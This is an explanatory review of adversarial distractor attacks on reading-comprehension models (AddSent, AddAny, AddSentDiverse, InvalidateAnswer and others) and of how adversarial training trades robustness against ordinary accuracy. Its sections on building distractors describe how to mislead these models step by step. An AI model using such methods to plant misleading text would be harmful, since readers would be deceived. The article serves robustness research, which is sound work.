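# Adversarial data augmentation in reading comprehension: robustness gained and ordinary accuracy lost

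## Reading comprehension, distractor attacks and adversarial augmentation

Reading comprehension, in natural-language processing, is the task of answering a question about a given passage, usually by marking a stretch of the passage's own words. Researchers train models on tens of thousands of worked examples and test them on examples held back from training. A model's score on the unaltered held-out examples is its ordinary accuracy, also called clean or standard accuracy. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed that adding one sentence to each passage could cut a model's score by more than half, although the sentence did not change the right answer and had little effect on human readers. An obvious defence is adversarial augmentation, which adds examples of the attack, with their correct answers, to the training data. This protects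 a model against the attack it has trained on, but the model often does somewhat worse on ordinary questions afterwards, and researchers have offered several explanations for that loss.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent pages of English Wikipedia. They paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity" in a passage about precipitation. A model is given no list of options and has to choose among all the spans in the passage. Additional workers answered the held-out questions again, so each of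 those questions has at least three reference answers.

Jia and Liang attacked SQuAD 1.1, in which the paragraph always contains the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes this as a root cause of the models' weakness, because a model can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. The paper's new dataset, SQuAD 2.0, lets models abstain and adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, each written so that something in the paragraph looks like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the text never gives, and a model might wrongly answer with the Act. The best architecture tested scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 (on the F1 scale explained below) but only 66.3 on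 SQuAD 2.0, where always abstaining would score 48.9.

*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is harder than SQuAD. The people who wrote its 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles saw only each article's headline and summary points, so they could not rephrase sentences from the article, and 9.5% of the questions have no answer there. A program that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question finds the right sentence 79.4% of the time in SQuAD and 35.4% of the time in NewsQA. Word matching therefore often works on SQuAD, and training on SQuAD rewards a model for learning it. It is a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the answer in the training data without requiring understanding.

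### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard. Exact match (EM) gives a prediction 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the predicted words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference words that appear in the prediction:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

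Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues found this kind of mismatch even between human annotators. EM is 0. Without the article, the reference has four words and the prediction has two, both of them in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2/3. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022), a course handout, gives the same EM and F1 for "Einstein" against "Albert Einstein". When there are several reference answers, the highest score counts, so if one annotator had also written "monsoon trough", both measures would be 1. On the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. Papers then average the scores over all questions and usually multiply by 100, so a "point" of F1 is a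 hundredth of the scale.

EM and F1 are strict enough that even people score badly on NewsQA, where four English speakers reached 69.4 F1 and only 46.5 EM. Trischler and colleagues attribute this to answers that differ only in form, such as "1996" and "in 1996". (They put the F1 of that pair at 0.5; the formula gives 2/3.) A large language model can now judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared this method with EM and F1 on four datasets and concluded that EM and F1 understate how well models do. Both scores are still in use. *ScalableRAG* (2026), on systems that look up documents before answering, reports a judge's score but also computes EM and F1 as SQuAD does. The understatement probably matters less in an experiment that scores one architecture on the same questions before and after augmentation, unless the augmentation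 has also changed where the model tends to start and end its answers.

### What counts as an attack

Jia and Liang start from the usual definition of accuracy. Write $p$ for the passage, $q$ for the question, $a$ for the correct answer and $f$ for the model, and let $v$ be the F1 score of the model's answer on one example. Standard accuracy over a test set of $N$ examples, numbered from $i = 1$ to $N$, is the average

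$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v\big((p_i, q_i, a_i),\, f\big).$$

An adversary $A$ is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model as well, and returns an altered example $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v\big(A(p_i, q_i, a_i, f),\, f\big).$$

The second formula would allow an adversary to replace the passage with nonsense, which would make every model fail. Jia and Liang therefore impose two conditions. The altered example must be valid, meaning that a person reading $p'$ would still judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$, and it must be close to the original. They leave "close" undefined in general, but their own attacks keep the question and answer unchanged and add one sentence $s$ to the end of the passage, so that $(p, q, a)$ becomes $(p + s, q, a)$. Such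 an example is valid as long as $s$ does not contradict the correct answer. The added sentence is a distractor, which resembles the question but does not answer it.

According to one SQuAD paragraph, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. BiDAF, a 2016 neural network and one of the main models in Jia and Liang's experiments, answered correctly when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. After Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model's answer changed to Jeff Dean.

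### How AddSent builds a distractor

Their main attack, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and it swaps names and numbers for a close neighbour in a table of word vectors, where words with similar uses lie near each other. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program stops and returns the original example.
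2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and wrote one fake answer for each. The true answer here is a proper noun that their software had not recognised as a named entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About fifty hand-written grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
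4. Five crowdworkers each repair the grammar of the sentence, and three more throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer. The program then tries every surviving version on the model under attack and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The distractors are often absurd. One, whose grammar was left uncorrected, reads "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." The examples are still valid because the passage still contains the true answer, unchanged. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases where the attack had succeeded against a BiDAF ensemble (several copies of the network voting together) and found only one distractor that a reader could take as answering the question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changes the meaning.

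AddOneSent skips AddSent's final selection step and adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model, and the sentence is the same whichever model is tested. AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time, trying other common words and words from the question, and keeps whichever word most lowers the F1 score expected from the model's probabilities over possible answers. The result is gibberish with many words from the question. The search takes thousands of queries to the model and uses its probabilities as well as its final answer, so AddAny requires far more access than AddSent does.

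### The 2017 results

Jia and Liang used AddSent and AddOneSent to test sixteen published models on 1,000 held-out SQuAD questions. None of the models had trained on distractors, and Jia and Liang had looked at only four of them while designing the attacks. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. They also gave the same examples to crowdworkers and took the majority vote of three workers on each.

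| | Unaltered | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble (highest unaltered score) | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single model (most robust) | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BiDAF, single model | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression (no neural network) | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of the sixteen models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Most of the 13.1-point human drop under AddSent comes from how the attack is scored, so it is not strong evidence that many of the examples were invalid. AddSent takes the worst result over up to five versions of an example, and if five groups of people answer one question, at least one will probably make a mistake. AddOneSent uses a single version, which makes the comparison fairer. Under it, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost almost 29 on average. People and models also made different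 kinds of error. When one of the four main models went from right to wrong under AddSent, its new answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time. The same was true of 27.3% of human failures, and the rest were presumably ordinary mistakes.

AddAny, which Jia and Liang ran only on the four main models, was even more destructive, cutting the models' average F1 from 75.7 to 6.7. Its word strings were much less effective against models they weren't built for. Strings built for a single Match-LSTM network reduced that network to 7.6 F1 but left the other three models between 54 and 61. AddSent's sentences transferred between models quite effectively, which suggests that the models share a weakness.

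These results are for old models, and newer ones do better but are still vulnerable. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran AddSent on over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. F1 under attack rose by about 1.5 points for every point of ordinary F1, with considerable scatter. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, tested the base version of RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained on SQuAD 2.0. Its F1 fell from 81.2 to 65.5 with one distractor at a random place in the passage, and to 45.3 with two. These figures are not exactly comparable with those of 2017, because the distractors are more varied than AddSent's and the dataset is different, but they strongly suggest that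 better pretraining had not removed the problem by then.

### Overstability

The idea of adversarial examples comes from computer vision, where an attacker adds noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and the classifier changes its label. Such a model is oversensitive, because it reacts to a change that leaves the picture's meaning intact. Text has no equivalent of invisible noise, because changing a single word can change what a sentence says. Jia and Liang exploit this. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" are statements about different men in different years. A model that treats them as interchangeable has the opposite weakness, overstability, which is a failure to change a prediction, or to reject a sentence, when a small edit has changed the meaning.

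The second half of that definition applies to distractors. AddSent leaves the correct answer unchanged, but an overstable model changes its answer because it fails to tell the distractor apart from a sentence that really addresses the question. The pattern of successes fits this explanation. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble withstood the attack, against 11.8% of those where it failed. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, so a distractor built from a short question may have few words in common with it.

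Other researchers have found overstability without adding any sentences. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) tests models with small edits to the passage, such as a negation or the word "almost", that change its meaning and therefore the correct answer. When models answered the unedited version correctly but got the edited one wrong, they repeated the old answer about 82% of the time. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) finds a similar fault in how models process questions, where they rely on a few words and give almost no weight to other nouns and adjectives that matter.

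Defending against distractors requires teaching a model to notice small differences, whereas defending against oversensitivity teaches it to ignore them. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that SQuAD gives little help with noticing them. Most of its answers are in sentences whose syntax resembles the question's, so a model is seldom penalised during training for relying on that resemblance.

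### Adding attacked examples to the training set

Adversarial augmentation supplies the missing penalty. The basic recipe is short:

- run the attack on examples from the training set, which produces passages with distractors in them;
- keep the original question and the original correct answer;
- train on the union of the attacked examples and the originals.

Augmentation keeps the original examples in the training set, so the model still trains on all of them. A loss of ordinary accuracy is therefore more puzzling than it would be if the attacked examples had replaced the originals.

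In image classification, adversarial training usually generates new examples against the current model at every training step. Jia and Liang judged this infeasible because their attacks were too slow, and paying crowdworkers to edit a sentence for every training example would have cost too much. Instead, they ran the first three steps of AddSent once and used the unedited sentences. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and adversarial data combined, and another on the original data alone for comparison. The model trained on the combined data withstood AddSent far better, but it did nearly as badly as the comparison model when they altered the attack slightly.

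Later versions of adversarial augmentation differ in ways that could affect the size of any loss in ordinary accuracy. Wang and Bansal added enough attacked examples to make up 20% of the training data. Maharana and Bansal paired every original example with an attacked version, using one of six kinds of attack chosen at random, and continued training a model already trained on the task with the enlarged set. Two of the six kinds rephrase the question or the answer sentence without adding a distractor. Another deletes the sentence containing the answer and adds a distractor, so the correct response changes to abstaining. This attack only makes sense with a dataset that has unanswerable questions, such as SQuAD 2.0.

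### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Papers on this subject often report that augmentation helps or hurts generalisation, which can mean performance on any of three held-out tests. One is the ordinary test, with unaltered examples from the dataset the model trained on. Another keeps the dataset but changes the attack, to test whether the model has learned to handle distractors in general or only the ones it has seen. Wang and Bansal used three such variants of AddSent. AddSentPrepend puts the distractor at the front of the passage, AddSentRandom puts it anywhere, and AddSentMod, which they took from Jia and Liang, puts it at the front and uses a different set of fake answers.

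The remaining test measures out-of-domain accuracy, the score on questions from another source. Researchers often train on SQuAD and test on NewsQA, but the results are hard to interpret because the two datasets differ in how people wrote the questions as well as in the text, and people also score about ten points lower on NewsQA. Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, so that little besides the source text changed. The leaderboard models they tested lost an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points of F1, respectively, while human readers lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0.

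Results on one of these tests are a poor guide to results on the others. Across Miller and colleagues' models, ordinary F1 accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variation in scores on the new sources, but only 73% of the variation under AddSent. Adversarial training can even raise scores on some tests while lowering them on others. Maharana and Bansal write that it "hurts generalization", and the model they trained on an even mixture of attacks scored lower on SQuAD's own test set than the model without augmentation. But the same training raised scores on the test sets of NewsQA and of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions paired with web documents.

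## How much ordinary accuracy is lost

Maharana and Bansal trained RoBERTa-base on a mixture of six types of adversarial examples, separately for SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA. They tested it on each type and on ordinary questions before and after this training. F1 on ordinary questions fell by 2.34 points on SQuAD 2.0 and barely changed on NewsQA.

### The six attacks

Maharana and Bansal give an example of each attack.

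- **AddSentDiverse**, which comes from Wang and Bansal, is a version of AddSent that puts the distractor at a random place and borrows its fake answer from another question in the dataset. For "In what country is Normandy located?" it produces "D-Day is located in the country of Sri Lanka."
- **AddKSentDiverse** adds K of these sentences at independent random places, with K set to 2 in the main experiment. For a question about which county is developing its business center, one distractor has "the county of Switzerland" developing its "art periphery" and the other has it developing its "home center".
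- **AddAnswerPosition** puts the correct answer in a sentence that does not support it. In the passage, the Rankine cycle is the thermodynamic basis of the steam engine; in the distractor, it is the basis of the "air engine". Maharana and Bansal changed the scoring for this attack so that the right words in the wrong sentence earn nothing.
- **InvalidateAnswer** swaps the answer's sentence for an AddSentDiverse distractor, so the model should abstain. One question asks where the Scottish Parliament has had its official home since 2004, and the distractor is about "the unofficial abroad of the Welsh Assembly".
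- **PerturbAnswer** swaps verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the answer's sentence for words with similar vectors, using a language model to pick the most natural result. It leaves the answer itself alone. "Refused to sign the Social Charter" becomes "repudiated to signature the Social Charter".
- **PerturbQuestion** uses a neural paraphrasing network to give the question a different syntax. "In what country is Normandy located?" becomes "Where does Normany exist?", with the misspelling.

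### Scores before and after training

The baseline was RoBERTa-base after up to five epochs (passes through the training data) on one of the datasets. Maharana and Bansal saved copies of the model along the way and kept the best one. They then trained this baseline for two more epochs on the doubled dataset of originals and attacked partners, with all six attacks equally likely. These are the F1 scores:

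| | SQuAD 2.0 before | SQuAD 2.0 after | NewsQA before | NewsQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 81.17 | 78.83 | 58.40 | 58.08 |
| AddSentDiverse | 65.50 | 68.00 | 51.47 | 61.13 |
| AddKSentDiverse (K = 2) | 45.31 | 79.44 | 48.31 | 62.31 |
| AddAnswerPosition | 68.91 | 80.16 | 49.20 | 56.90 |
| InvalidateAnswer | 77.75 | 91.41 | 24.03 | 67.57 |
| PerturbQuestion | 43.67 | 60.91 | 36.76 | 44.99 |
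| PerturbAnswer | 71.97 | 76.42 | 59.08 | 60.74 |

Training helped against every attack on both datasets, though the gains varied widely. On SQuAD, the trained model scored 79.44 with two distractors in the passage but only 68.00 with one, even though one should be easier. Maharana and Bansal don't explain this. One guess is that the two test sets contain different questions, since the program cannot build a distractor for every question.

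The loss on SQuAD 2.0 looks real. Maharana and Bansal randomly split the official development set into a validation half, which gave the scores above, and a test half. On the test half, F1 fell 2.22 points, from 80.64 to 78.42, nearly the same loss as on the validation half. Exact match is less consistent, falling 2.86 points on the validation half and 1.32 on the test half. The NewsQA loss may not exist. It was 0.32 points on the validation set, and on the test set F1 rose slightly, from 57.02 to 57.21. A good explanation of the SQuAD 2.0 loss should therefore also account for why training with the same six attacks barely changed accuracy on NewsQA.

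### When the exchange pays

Whether a loss of 2.34 points is worth accepting depends on how often the model will face attacks. Suppose that a share $p$ of its inputs are attacked. Let $c$ be the ordinary F1 that training costs and $g$ the adversarial F1 that it gains. Training then changes the average score by

$$p\,g - (1 - p)\,c,$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + g}.$$

For AddKSentDiverse on SQuAD 2.0, $g$ is 79.44 − 45.31 = 34.13, so the threshold is 2.34 / 36.47, or about 6%. Training gives a net gain if more than about one input in sixteen contains a pair of distractors. The threshold is 12% for PerturbQuestion, 15% for InvalidateAnswer, 17% for AddAnswerPosition and 34% for PerturbAnswer. For AddSentDiverse it is 48%, because the gain was only 2.5 points. The 48% depends on the strange score of 68.00. If the model had done as well with one distractor as with two, the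 threshold would have been 14%, which is also the threshold for an even mixture of all six attacks.

On NewsQA, the threshold is 16% for PerturbAnswer and 4% or lower for every other attack. PerturbAnswer was barely an attack on this dataset, since a model not trained against it scored slightly higher on the altered passages than on the originals.

The calculation treats a point of F1 as equally valuable on ordinary and attacked inputs, which is often wrong. A planted answer that somebody wants the reader to believe may do more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the attacks in use are the ones in the training data. If attackers switch to other attacks, $g$ shrinks and the threshold rises, while the model still loses $c$ on ordinary questions.

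### Wrong labels as a possible cause

In Maharana and Bansal's comparison, ordinary accuracy fell after this training, but several things changed at once, so the cause is unclear. Bad data is one possible cause. If a distractor happens to answer the question, training penalises the model for a reasonable answer. If a paraphrased question has changed in meaning, training still rewards the old answer, which encourages the model to ignore how questions are worded.

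Maharana and Bansal gave 96 attacked samples, sixteen from each attack, to one person, who chose the right answer for 85.6% of them. The errors don't necessarily mean that one label in seven is wrong, because people also make mistakes on unaltered questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 human answers to each held-out SQuAD 2.0 question, and the majority answers still scored only 86.3 EM and 89.0 F1 on the development set. They also inspected 100 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7% had an answer. So 85.6% from one annotator is close to normal. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, and Maharana and Bansal report no score for the same person on the unaltered versions.

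The average accuracy could be acceptable even if one attack produced many wrong labels. The person got about 14 of the 96 samples wrong, and there is no breakdown by attack. If most of those errors came from the sixteen PerturbQuestion samples, most labels for that attack could be wrong while the other five attacks were nearly clean. There is some reason to suspect PerturbQuestion, because it had the lowest F1 after training on both datasets, as one would expect if some of its paraphrases no longer determine an answer. Maharana and Bansal also later ran two automatic searches for the mixtures of attacks that gave the best ordinary SQuAD accuracy, and both searches left PerturbQuestion out. But a valid attack that was hard to learn from might produce the same pattern.

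Noisy labels do not always visibly reduce ordinary accuracy. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, edited questions so that the passage should no longer answer them, and searched for edits that made BERT-large, another pretrained model, more confident in its original answer. They inspected 100 successful attacks of each of two kinds. When the edit swapped in another word of the same part of speech, only 51% of the attacks were valid; 24% of the new questions made no sense and 15% still had the original answer. When the edit swapped names, dates or other entities, 84% were valid, though one swap only changed "annual" to "every year". They nevertheless report that training against these attacks made models more robust without reducing ordinary test performance. The attacks they inspected were on evaluation questions, so the rate of wrong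 labels in their training data may have been different. Still, their result makes it harder to assume that a moderate number of bad labels must lower accuracy by two points.

### A larger share of unanswerable examples

InvalidateAnswer turns answerable examples into unanswerable ones, and training on more of these may make a model abstain too readily. The increase in the share of unanswerable examples is modest. In SQuAD 2.0, 43,498 of the 130,319 training examples (33%) are unanswerable. If InvalidateAnswer produced a sixth of the attacked versions of answerable examples, the unanswerable share of the doubled dataset would be about 39%.

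The mixture of attacks used in training affects how often the model abstains. Abstaining is the only correct response to an InvalidateAnswer example, so F1 on that attack is the percentage of examples on which the model abstains. The SQuAD baseline abstained on 77.75% of them, and the model trained on all six attacks abstained on 91.41%. The model that Maharana and Bansal trained on AddSentDiverse alone abstained on only 70.91%, and the one they trained on AddSentDiverse and the two rephrasing attacks abstained on 71.62%.

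Training on unanswerable questions can lower a model's accuracy on answerable ones by making it abstain needlessly. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in tests of three pretrained models. RoBERTa scored 91.5 F1 on answerable questions after training on SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable ones, but only 84.8 after training on SQuAD 2.0, which does. When the SQuAD 2.0 model could not abstain, it scored 91.4, so nearly all of the 6.7-point loss came from questions where it had ranked "unanswerable" above a good answer. BERT lost more, falling from 88.4 to 78.4, and recovered completely when it had to answer.

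But that loss is only on answerable questions, and half of the SQuAD 2.0 development set is unanswerable. Abstaining more often raises the score on that half. The augmented training set is also closer to the development set's mix, with 39% of its questions unanswerable compared with 33% in the original, so the change could just as well have raised the overall score. The NewsQA results are further evidence against this explanation. Abstention on InvalidateAnswer examples rose from 24.03% to 67.57%, a far bigger shift than on SQuAD, yet ordinary F1 fell by at most 0.32. Both automatic searches also kept InvalidateAnswer in their best mixtures for ordinary SQuAD accuracy.

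Extra abstention is therefore probably not the main cause, but nobody has tested this on these models. Tran and colleagues' method would test it without retraining, by removing the option to abstain and checking whether the gap between the baseline and the augmented model closes on answerable questions. Maharana and Bansal report only the combined score for answerable and unanswerable questions.

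### Two more epochs of training

The augmented model also had more training than the baseline. Maharana and Bansal had already chosen the baseline's best saved checkpoint, and two epochs on a doubled dataset involve as many examples as four further epochs on the original. Long training can lower held-out accuracy even on clean data, because the model starts to fit peculiarities of its training examples. The obvious control is to continue training the baseline on unaltered examples for the same number of steps, but neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes it.

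In the appendix, Maharana and Bansal vary the amount of augmentation, using a different mixture of attacks chosen for transfer to NewsQA. A model trained on SQuAD scored 49.73, 49.84 and 49.62 F1 on NewsQA with one, two and three attacked examples for every original. Using between 20% and 100% of SQuAD to build the augmented dataset also made little difference. But these experiments measured out-of-domain accuracy, so they cannot show whether more training, or more attacked data, lowers accuracy on SQuAD.

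There is indirect evidence that extra training does not explain all of the loss. The models trained on the searched mixtures started from the same baseline and were also trained further on augmented data, but they scored 81.63 and 81.71 F1, slightly above the baseline's 81.17. If further training were harmful whatever the data, these models should have lost accuracy too. The comparison is imperfect because Maharana and Bansal retuned the training settings after the searches and do not make clear whether they also did so for the even mixture.

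### The loss in other studies

Other experiments give very different figures for the loss. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) measured a 7% loss in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, but they continued training on a few hundred attacked examples without mixing in any originals. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report the largest loss in the table below, in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*. They trained ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters, on a mixture with 20% attacked examples; the larger ELECTRA-base gained 4.5 points from the same training method. They used 10,570 SQuAD training examples, the same number as in the development set they tested on, so the two sets may overlap, which would make ordinary accuracy after training look better than it was. *Power in Numbers* (2024) also reports lower ordinary accuracy for every ELECTRA-small model trained on adversarial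 sentences.

At the other end, Jia and Liang found a loss of 0.7 points, which could be due to chance if they measured it on their usual sample of 1,000 questions. The studies differ in their models, metrics and the amount of attacked data they used, so the figures do not form a trend over time.

| Study | Year | Model | Metric | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | 2017 | BiDAF | F1, SQuAD 1.1 | 0.7 points |
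| Wang and Bansal | 2018 | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo word vectors | F1, SQuAD 1.1 | 1.2 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 2019 | BiDAF | F1, SQuAD 1.1 | about 7% |
| Maharana and Bansal | 2020 | RoBERTa-base | F1, SQuAD 2.0 | 2.3 points |
| Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh | 2026 | ELECTRA-small | EM, SQuAD 1.1 | 15.3 points |

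## First explanation: the model learns the pattern of the attack

An attack that follows fixed rules produces examples that share patterns. AddSent always puts its distractor at the end of the passage, and when the true answer is a person's name, the fake answer is always "Jeff Dean". A model can therefore get the attacked training examples right by ignoring last sentences and the name Jeff Dean, without checking whether a sentence answers the question. On this view, ordinary accuracy falls because some real answers are also in last sentences, and a model that has learned to ignore those sentences will miss them.

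This explanation also implies that the protection should fail against attacks that don't follow the pattern. Researchers have tested this prediction far more often than the claim about ordinary accuracy, and the evidence for it is much better.

### Retraining BiDAF

Jia and Liang proposed this view in 2017 after retraining BiDAF. These are the F1 scores of the two models they compared:

| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD alone | Trained on SQuAD plus AddSent examples |
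|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod differs from AddSent by putting its distractors at the start of the paragraph and using new fake answers ("Charles Babbage" replaces "Jeff Dean"). The model trained on SQuAD alone scored about the same against both, so AddSentMod is not a stronger attack. Yet retraining raised the score by 35.6 points against AddSent and only 4.9 against AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

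The ordinary score suggests that the model does not completely ignore the last sentence. The score dropped by only 0.7 points, equivalent to seven questions in a thousand going from entirely right to entirely wrong. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) sorted SQuAD's training examples by the sentence containing the answer. About 32% of the answers were in the first sentence, 24% in the second, 18% in the third, 12% in the fourth and 14% further on. Wang and Bansal give three, five and seven sentences as typical passage lengths, so the last sentence probably holds a tenth of the answers or more. A model that never answered from it would lose something like seven points.

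The original examples in the training set are probably what kept the loss small. Suppose that the last sentence holds the answer in a share $q$ of the original examples, and that attacked examples make up a share $r$ of the training set. An attacked example never has its answer in the last sentence, because the distractor is there. Over the whole training set, the share of examples with a last-sentence answer is therefore

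$$(1 - r)\,q.$$

About half the examples in Jia and Liang's training set had an adversarial sentence added at the end, so the last sentence contained the answer half as often as before. A model that learned this would choose answers from the last sentence somewhat less often, but its answer would change only where it had scored another answer almost as highly. It could also learn to give the last sentence less weight only when that sentence closely resembles the question, which would reduce ordinary accuracy even less.

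### How easily models learn positions

A model can learn to rely almost entirely on the answer's position when the training data contain no exceptions to a positional pattern. Ko and colleagues trained BERT on only the 28,263 SQuAD examples with the answer in the first sentence. It then scored 85.81 F1 on test questions with first-sentence answers and 12.12 on the rest. BiDAF scored 72.91 and 4.34, and XLNet, another pretrained model, scored 87.24 and 16.77.

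BERT scored 37.48 F1 on the whole development set after the biased training, but 85.06 after training on a random sample of the same size, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the low score. Shuffling the sentences within the biased training passages raised the score to 81.90, which confirms that the position of the answer was the problem.

On the full training set, however, position seems to matter little for ordinary accuracy. Ko and colleagues also trained BERT with a method that supplies the usual positions of answers separately during training, so that the model gains little by learning them. Its ordinary F1 was 88.44 or 88.87, depending on the variant, compared with 88.63 after normal training. If BERT loses at most 0.2 points without positional cues, slightly distorting those cues probably has little effect either. Position is therefore a less likely explanation for losses of one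 or two points in models trained on plenty of original examples.

### Varying the distractors

Wang and Bansal tried to remove the pattern from the training data. Their attack, AddSentDiverse, varies both the distractor's place and the fake answer, so a fake city can be any city that answers another SQuAD training question. They trained BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo word vectors in three ways and measured F1 on ordinary questions and four attacks:

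| Training data | Ordinary | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD plus AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD plus AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Training on AddSent again gave narrow protection. When the model failed on a randomly placed distractor, it took its answer from the distractor 77.0% of the time, so it had not learned to recognise such sentences wherever they appeared. A model trained on AddSentDiverse scored 2.6 points lower than the AddSent-trained model against AddSent itself, but 17 to 30 points higher against the other three attacks.

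The table also separates the effects of the two changes that Jia and Liang combined in AddSentMod. Moving the distractor from the end to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. For this model at least, position accounts for about five-sixths of the total drop.

Wang and Bansal then varied only the distractor's place in the training examples:

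| Place of the distractor in training | F1, distractor at the end | F1, distractor at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

They used the third-sentence and sixth-sentence models to test a prediction. Let $X$ be the distractor's position counted from the front of the training passages, and $Y$ its position counted from the back, with 0 for the last sentence. In a test passage of $n$ sentences, they score the suspicion that should fall on sentence $a$ as

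$$P(X = a) + P(Y = n - a).$$

A good placement strategy teaches the model to discount every position in the passage about equally, and random placement comes close. Always putting the distractor third in training should make a model slightly better against distractors at the end than at the front, because the third sentence is the last one in a short passage. Always putting it sixth should make the model much better at the end, presumably because many passages are too short to have a sixth sentence and the distractor goes last. As predicted, both models did better at the end, by 2.7 points with third place and 13.3 with sixth. This is stronger evidence than the original BiDAF result, because the distractor positions used in training correctly predicted how new models would fail.

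Fake answers had a smaller effect. With random placement but a fixed list of fake answers, F1 fell from 77.37 on AddSentPrepend to 73.65 on AddSentMod, which differs only in its fake answers. With varied fake answers, F1 fell only from 77.45 to 77.06.

### Variety and ordinary accuracy

AddSentDiverse's wider protection did not restore accuracy on ordinary questions. F1 on these questions was 84.65 without adversarial training, 83.76 with AddSent and 83.49 with AddSentDiverse. Placing the distractors at random leaves real answers distributed over the passage almost exactly as they were in the original data, so it should not teach the model to avoid any particular position. If avoiding last sentences had caused the loss, the loss should have shrunk with AddSentDiverse, but it grew from 0.9 to 1.2 points.

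The increase is probably noise, because the random-placement model in the second table appears to follow the same recipe as the AddSentDiverse model in the first, yet their scores under AddSent differ by 0.6 points. But removing a pattern that accounted for 28 points under attack did not visibly improve accuracy on ordinary questions.

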